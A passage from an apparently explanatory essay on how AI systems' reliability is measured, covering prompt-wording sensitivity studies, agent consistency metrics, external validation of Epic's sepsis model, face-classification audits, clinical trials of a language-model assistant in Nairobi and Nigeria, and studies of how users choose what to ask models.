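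Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a fault in the matching. Suppose a pool contains 900 photographs that 60% of people would pick and 100 that 80% would pick (invented numbers). If ten workers look at each, about 109 of the first group and 30 of the second will get exactly eight votes. Most photographs that seem to have a frequency of 80% are therefore harder ones that got extra votes by chance. The original ImageNet had fewer such photographs because its makers had already filtered out most of the hard ones.

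Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers, who picked the original ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias left about 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point fall unexplained. Most of the fall seems to have come from harder photographs that Recht and colleagues included while trying to reproduce the original mix.

### The same question in other words

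Researchers can reword a question without collecting new data. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, of prompts that included a few worked examples before the question. The largest difference in accuracy they found between formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions didn't remove the sensitivity.

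The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. A benchmark that gives every model the same format may therefore favour some by accident. This is a more serious problem than the uniform fall on ImageNet.

Rankings changed less when Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and tested 34 models on the originals and the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, 28 models did better on the original wording than on random mixtures of wordings, five did about equally well and one did worse. Across the six tests, the models' answers changed with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions. But the models' ranking on the paraphrases was close to their ranking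 on the originals.

Among the larger models, those with higher accuracy changed their answers less often, while among the smaller models, those with higher accuracy changed them more often. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores near 25%, which suggests that they picked the same option every time and would therefore be perfectly consistent but useless.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used more rewordings, about 20 per problem, and more drastic ones. They rewrote problems as stories, as computer code, or for a chef or a detective, and in some they reversed the order of the paragraphs. A second language model discarded versions that seemed to have a different answer. They tested eight models that anyone can download, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

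| Model | Right on original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one | Share of right answers lost in some wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% |

Better models seem less sensitive to wording, since they keep more of their right answers, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from Thakur and colleagues' figures. Thakur and colleagues conclude instead that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because those models lose far more points than they gain. But a model that gets 94.8% right can gain at most 5.2 points.

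The "every wording" column is also a very strict standard. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each wording right, it would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. In an analysis with about 13 rewordings per problem, the result changed in at least one wording for 67.2% of problems. A single random rewording revealed only 30% of those changes, so it changed the result on about 20% of all problems. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone who asks a question once, in her own words. Some of those changes were from wrong to right.

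Some of the rewordings may have been faulty. The most damaging kind, which broke a problem into a series of smaller questions, made the models lose 48.9% of their correct answers. In the published example, the original problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4 replied to the reworded version that it didn't have enough information. The researchers print only part of that version, and that part contains no measurements. If the rest has none either, Phi-4's reply was correct. No human checked the rewordings or the marking. When other language models did the rewording and marking, the average share of problems on which a right answer turned wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

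### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also do worse on a reworded question because it saw the original during training, a problem known as contamination. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models lost accuracy on reworded science questions. Navarro Carranza took this as a sign of memorisation or brittleness, but the drop can't show which caused it.

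If a model has memorised a test, its score overstates its reliability for almost all users, because most of their questions are new to it, however they word them. If the model is only sensitive to wording, some users will get results as good as the test score suggests, or better, and others will get worse results.

Lunardi and colleagues suspect contamination because more models lost accuracy on the older tests. But they compared only six tests, and the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. All six tests came out between 2017 and 2020, so most of the models could have been trained on any of them.

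Memorisation can't easily explain why rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. On a set of hard maths problems, Mistral-7B solved 9.0% in the original wording and 46.6% in at least one wording. Models may still have memorised some of the answers they lost when questions were reworded. Researchers could separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording by writing new questions, which no model could have memorised, and putting each in several wordings.

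### Running an agent again

A system can even give different results on exactly the same case. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this for AI agents. They use "accuracy" for an agent's average success rate and "reliability" for how steady and predictable it is, so an agent can be accurate but unreliable.

They ran each task five times, a practice that members of the group recommended to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

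$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the researchers average this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, while another solves every task three times in five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their consistency is 1 and 0.04. Users of the first can learn which tasks to keep away from it, and users of the second can't.

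The full consistency score also depends on whether the agent performs the same actions in the same order and whether its costs stay similar. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

For robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and divided the new accuracy by the original accuracy, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They made three kinds of change:

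- five paraphrases of each task, written by a language model
- tool failures, such as a refused login, with a probability of 20%
- new data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00"

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

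One study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, which simulates such work. The study left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Leaving them out raised accuracy for all the agents. It also made the agents look less overconfident, because the faulty answer key had marked some of their correct work as wrong.

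Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of this lag may come from how the researchers define consistency. An agent that always fails a task gets a consistency score of 1 on it. A better model that succeeds at random half the time has an average score of only 0.2 over five runs, although its users are better off. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until agents are perfect, progress on hard tasks can lower their consistency scores.

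The agents were only modestly consistent, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Thakur and colleagues relied on the same setting to rule out chance and ran each wording only once, so some of the changes they attributed to wording might have appeared if they had asked the original question again.

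Most agents coped well with tool failures and new data formats, but some were much more sensitive to paraphrases than others. When the researchers reworded the instructions, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent on the open web may start a quite different search and build on the mistake.

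Sensitivity to wording has therefore probably shrunk, but not disappeared. Rabanser and colleagues describe the improvement in the latest models as modest. It is hard to say how much sensitivity has changed since LLaMA-2-13B, because none of the later studies repeated the formatting experiment on the same tasks. The closest comparison is from Thakur and colleagues, who found that models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when given extra white space.

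### How often people use the harmful wordings

These experiments show that a score depends on choices the test's makers could easily have made differently. They don't show how often the system fails users as a result. For example, an experiment can measure how well the symptom assistant handles "she feels hot", but not how many parents write that. As Zhao points out about the 76-point difference, the effect on users depends on how often people use each format. That information belongs in an operational profile.

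Averaging over a researcher's rewordings doesn't solve this, because the researcher chose them. Thakur and colleagues' software set the number of versions of each kind based on features of the problem, such as whether it contained names or units. Some of these versions, such as a maths problem rewritten for a detective, are ones few people would write in real use. The result is a larger test set that is still chosen by its designer, though it is useful for finding weaknesses.

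How often each wording occurs matters less if a system does about equally well on every wording, but a robustness score close to 1 doesn't establish that. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and it scores a perfect 1.

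## Hospital and audit studies of systems in use

Researchers can test a finished system where people use it to find out how often users bring it cases it handles badly. External validation means testing the system on cases from a place or group that had no part in building it. A hospital typically records the system's output for every patient over several months, decides by its own rule which patients had the disease, and compares the output with those decisions. The hospital doesn't have to estimate an operational profile, because it tests the system on its actual patients.

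### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan.

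Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

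Epic and the researchers had counted different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he thought the billing codes it used to identify sepsis were too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model's AUC at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

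In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
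|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did about as well as Epic had reported, and it beat the old one at all four sites. But a hospital can't simply copy another's alarm threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

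### Which patients the hospital sees

Wong and colleagues suggest that the second version is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two referral centres, where fewer than half the cases began in the emergency department. But those hospitals also had more complicated patients and longer stays, and four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

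Even if the model catches the same share of cases everywhere, its alarms are less trustworthy where sepsis is rarer. Let π be the share of visits with sepsis, *a* the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm, and *b* the share of other visits that do. The probability that a flagged patient has sepsis is then

$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}$$

At Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The system flagged 60% of them and 17% of the patients without sepsis, so 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of patients had sepsis. If the system flagged the same percentages of patients with and without sepsis there, only 6% of flagged patients would have sepsis.

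A large group of easy cases can also raise the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but in 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall figure is higher because most of the comparisons behind it are between people with sepsis and people well enough to go home. The lower figure is more relevant to a ward doctor, who has to distinguish between patients who are all sick enough to be admitted.

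### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for the same visits and scores under three definitions of sepsis. It was 0.94 under a definition based on one that American hospitals use to report the quality of their care, 0.89 under the usual research definition, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

An alarm helps only if it comes before the doctor notices the problem. When the researchers counted only scores produced before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Counting only scores produced before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower it. At the four sites in the other study, allowing for the earliest sign that a clinician suspected sepsis lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

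The result also depends on what testers count as one case. Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of the patients it flagged during their visit had sepsis. But when each score was counted as a separate case, and an alarm was counted as right only if sepsis began within four hours, about 2% of alarms were right.

Sometimes the recorded outcome isn't the one that users care about. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. Developers often train it on records of who was arrested again. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same offences, the software can be good at predicting who will be arrested but bad at predicting who will commit a crime.

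An alarm can change the record that researchers use to judge it. Under the research definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a false alarm might prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

### Cases the system would not judge

A success rate looks better when it leaves out the cases on which the system gave no usable answer. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining cases in time, or about 42% of all cases. At Emory, where the researchers excluded only 10%, the corresponding figure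 is 54%. A hospital that does blood tests faster would therefore get more warnings from the same model.

Google had a similar problem in Thailand with a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In a 2019 study of 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai screening programme, the system caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders caught 74%. But the researchers had used only photographs clear enough to grade.

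For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) without grading them. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and slow internet connections delayed the results. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to see a specialist, even if the nurse could read the image herself.

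If the disease was equally common in the rejected images, a system that catches 97% of cases in clear photographs would catch about 77% of all cases by itself. Referring every patient whose image was rejected would find the cases among them, but only if those patients made the journey.

A later trial in nine Thai clinics, published in 2022, had better results. Among about 7,650 patients, the system caught 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same images. The 91% isn't directly comparable with the 97% from the earlier study, which used a broader definition of the disease.

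### Error rates for each group

The best-known evidence on face software like that in Buijsman's example comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. None of the companies reported a standard benchmark score in its documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and calculated error rates by sex and skin type.

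| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

IBM's error rate over all the portraits was 12.1%. It would have been about 5% on a hypothetical set with 60% lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women, 15% darker-skinned men and 5% darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned faces make up 80% of that set, which is similar to their share in two established benchmarks, about 80% in one and 86% in the other.

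*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit after all three companies had updated their software. It also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively, for darker-skinned women. These rates suggest that the first audit had pushed the companies it named to improve. But the second audit used the same portraits as the first, so those companies might have tuned their software to them. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the gender feature.

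These audits used portraits chosen by researchers, not pictures submitted by the companies' customers, so they don't show how often the software failed in use. Blurred or badly lit pictures might produce more errors in every group.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

A language model gave better results in everyday use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem seems. The clinician must read a red warning but can disregard it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool for Penda and OpenAI in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits.

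Penda had already audited 100 outputs of an earlier version and given 85 of them one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. But clinicians had to request that version's advice and used it in only about 60% of visits, whereas the new version ran automatically.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The two groups handled 39,579 visits according to the study's breakdown, or 39,849 according to its abstract. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

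Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reported number of visits needed to prevent one error implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Most of the benefit appeared after Penda changed how its staff used the tool. During the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could have been chance. Penda made the tool respond faster during that month. Afterwards it coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. It also asked them to write their notes before sending a patient for medicine, so that the advice arrived in time. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the following weeks, although the underlying model was the same.

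When two of the doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only about 61% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published figures, compared with about 50% by chance. Because the doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, random disagreement would tend to hide its benefit rather than create a false one. A more serious worry is that they saw only the notes. If the tool led clinicians to write fuller notes, the doctors might have found fewer errors even when patients received the same care.

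When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

### Better notes, but were patients better off?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

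After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. But the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment changed the direction of the result, probably because the groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients, while those without it saw 24.

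The notes did improve. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. This agrees with Korom and colleagues' result, and both can be true even if patients recovered equally well with and without the tool. Raters had found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed within two weeks for only about 2% of patients, so most of those errors can't have led to a failure in that time.

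The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If the tool prevented 13% of treatment failures, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%. To detect that drop reliably by the usual standards, the trial would have needed about 43,000 patients in each group, even ignoring similarities between patients of the same clinician.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of doctors who had examined the patients with those of doctors who hadn't. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

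The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments. Academic doctors who had only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The comments also led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. Overall, the health workers detected no more disease.

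The language model received only what the health worker had written down, just as the symptom assistant receives only what the layperson types. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that the doctor had noted, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that would bring their plans closer to the doctor's.

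### Testing AI like a drug

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they help patients. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors could learn to rely on AI in much the same way. According to Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, he thought that knowledge of drugs and machine learning both rely on associations, lack a full theory, and leave the inner workings obscure.

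Some researchers have modeled their studies closely on drug trials. In one study that Ratti and Zuchowski describe, 80,033 women who came for breast screening had their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI system greatly reduced the readers' workload.

Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the comparison with drugs can suggest a research strategy but can't prove that the same trials will work for AI. Medical researchers learned from experience that randomised trials work. The fact that they work doesn't follow from the three shared features, so we can't infer that the same trials will suit anything else with those features.

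A drug helps only at the right dose, at the right time and in the right patients, so its developers look for the best conditions and for the limits beyond which it stops being useful. Ratti and Zuchowski think AI researchers should borrow this part of drug development too. The makers of an AI system would provide similar information, including what the system is for, who should use it, with what equipment and data, and how they measured its performance. For the eye-screening system, this information would have to include the need for a dark room. A hospital could then compare these conditions with its own.

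They don't say how similar the conditions must be, and Buijsman had the same difficulty with similar inputs. The comparison with drugs also weakens once a system is in use. A pill has the same ingredients in Michigan and Atlanta, but Epic's second version was tuned separately at each site. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to one version of a language model and that newer ones will probably do better. The users change too. Over Penda's first study, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. In a trial that started with those clinicians, the tool would have fewer errors to prevent.

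### From one site to the next

The large samples in these studies give precise figures for the hospitals that took part, but much less precise predictions for others. At each of the four hospital systems that tested Epic's second version, the AUC had a margin of error of about 0.01, but the AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four. If we treat these sites as a random sample and assume that AUCs are normally distributed, the 95% range for a fifth site runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Testing at more sites could narrow that range, while adding patients at the same four would hardly change it.

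The same caution applies to the trials of language models. Penda is a private urban network that already audited its clinicians regularly. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards of care. The Nigerian health workers had less training than doctors, yet the doctors who saw their patients noticed little benefit. That study also used different instructions for the model and a different way of judging success, so we can't tell whether the setting explains the result.

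A hospital can get its own figure by running the system silently before anyone acts on its output, as Mass General Brigham did. This also prevents the alarms from influencing which patients doctors record as having sepsis. Continued monitoring, which some laws require of a system's makers, can catch later changes. A silent test can't show how staff will respond to the system. When Penda's clinicians first got AI Consult, they left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings.

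## Experiments with people using the system

To learn what people will type into a system and how they will use its replies, researchers can give people a task, let some of them use the system, and compare their results with those of the system working alone.

### Laypeople with medical scenarios

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran such a trial for *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint since published in a journal. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical situations, chosen from ten that doctors had written, and to say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source they liked.

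When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, on average. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well as these people on both measures.

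During the conversations, many people left out details the models needed, and the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of cases. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion out of several, so roughly half of the relevant conditions the models had named were missing from the final answers.

The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones. Neither their results nor scores on medical exam questions predicted where real users would fail. A company that tests the symptom assistant on simulated parents would therefore need evidence that the simulated parents leave out the same information as real parents.

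The people in the trial weren't ill, and it is hard to say how this affected the results. A frightened parent might answer the model's questions more carefully than a paid volunteer, but might also miss important symptoms that the volunteers were given in writing. All three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Testing the newer models without users would hardly show this, because the old ones already scored about 95% on naming conditions when given the full scenario.

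### How people decide what to ask

The researchers chose the medical problems in the Oxford trial, but in ordinary use people choose which questions to give a model, partly by guessing where it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for the way someone infers from a model's answer to one question how likely it is to succeed on another.

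If people choose questions this way, the operational profile depends on the system. Let *P(d | f)* be the share of kind *d* among the questions that people give to model *f*, and let *s<sub>f</sub>(d)* be the model's success rate on that kind. Its reliability is then

$$R(f) = \sum_d P(d \mid f)\, s_f(d)$$

Improving the model changes both terms. It succeeds more often, but it may also persuade people to give it questions it can't answer.

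Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that never make a mistake in arithmetic. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve hard problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics. Suppose she has 100 questions of each of the three kinds.

| | Questions she gives it | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
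|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| More capable model | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The more capable model has a lower success rate but gives her twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains her 1 point and a wrong one loses her *L* points, she scores 100 points with the simpler model and 200 − 100*L* with the more capable one. She is worse off with the more capable model only if a wrong answer loses her more points than a right one gains her.

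Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two such models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. It happens if people give the better model questions it fails and the weaker one questions it can answer. The researchers ran a survey to find out whether real people behave anything like this.

Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. Most random pairs of questions produced no change in the estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs they expected to produce one.

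People changed their minds in fairly predictable ways. After training on the survey, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict whether a person's estimate would change with an AUC of 0.81. A rule based only on whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but the researchers had given it only ten examples, compared with more than 18,000 for BERT. By BERT's predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's mind than a right one (46% against 32%).

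### When the more capable model does worse

The researchers then checked whether people's expectations matched what eight models could do. If *b* is the predicted belief that a model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The number α determines how much a mistake matters. It has the same role as *L* in the earlier diagnosis example, so a user should give the model a question only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α). Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and scaled them so that perfect expectations would score 1.

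| Confidence needed before using the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes and successes had equal weight, and it still scored best when mistakes had 90% of the weight. At 99%, it scored worst, and Alpaca, a small model that had scored worst at equal weight, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

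This result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in the model on questions it gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions and print no margins of error beside the scores. GPT-4 also answered far fewer questions wrongly, but the scaled scores don't reflect this.

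Participants in the study did not give a model any work to do. The final comparison used BERT's predictions of what people would believe, based on a single earlier answer. A person who needed 99% confidence in a model but had only 62% would not give it the question. People have also had two years since the study to learn what language models are bad at. The survey provides good evidence that people generalise in predictable ways, but much less evidence that these generalisations make stronger models worse in practice.

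### Knowing where a system will fail

A user can avoid a system's mistakes if she can predict which questions it will get wrong. In their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues counted correct, avoidant and incorrect answers, and compared the errors with how hard people found the questions. The models failed more often on questions that people thought were hard. But even the more capable models made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. People who did check often accepted wrong answers as right.

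Some of the same researchers have proposed making predictability a goal in its own right. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Car A mostly fails on winding roads, and car B mostly fails in fog. The failures of cars C and D depend on both conditions, while those of cars E and F have no simple relationship to either.

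In a simplified version, car A always succeeds on journeys with gentle bends, which make up 62.5% of the total, and always fails on the rest. Its owner can look at a map and use the car only where it works. Car E has a 62.5% chance of success on every journey, so its owner has to accept that chance each time or leave the car at home.

To measure this, Zhou and colleagues compare a prediction with what happens. Let *p̂* be the predicted chance of success and *v* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With squared error as the penalty, a system's unpredictability is the smallest average error that any allowed method of prediction can achieve:

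$$U = \min_{\hat p \in F}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - v)^2\big]$$

Someone who knows only the average predicts 62.5% for every journey, for an error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. The owner, who knows which roads the simplified car A fails on, has an error of 0. The result depends on *F*, the set of methods allowed, so a car may be predictable to an engineer with a weather station and unpredictable to a passenger. The earlier argument for grouping cases by what a user can tell apart leads to the same conclusion.

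Predictability is no substitute for success. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of software that sends complaints to one of five departments. If it always chooses a wrong one, it is perfectly predictable and useless. (Their figure for software that chooses at random looks mistaken. They put its predictability at 20%, but a person who expected it to be wrong every time would be right 80% of the time.)

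They suggest that the predictions could come from people, the AI system itself or a separate program. A separate program might help most where people's expectations are poor. It would still need test cases like the ones users bring, because a predictor trained on clear summer roads couldn't reliably predict how the system would perform in fog.

### Developers working on their own projects

Software developers are better placed than most people to learn where an AI system helps, because they use it for hours and can test what it produces. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested whether developers do learn this. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years.

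The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two models from Anthropic.

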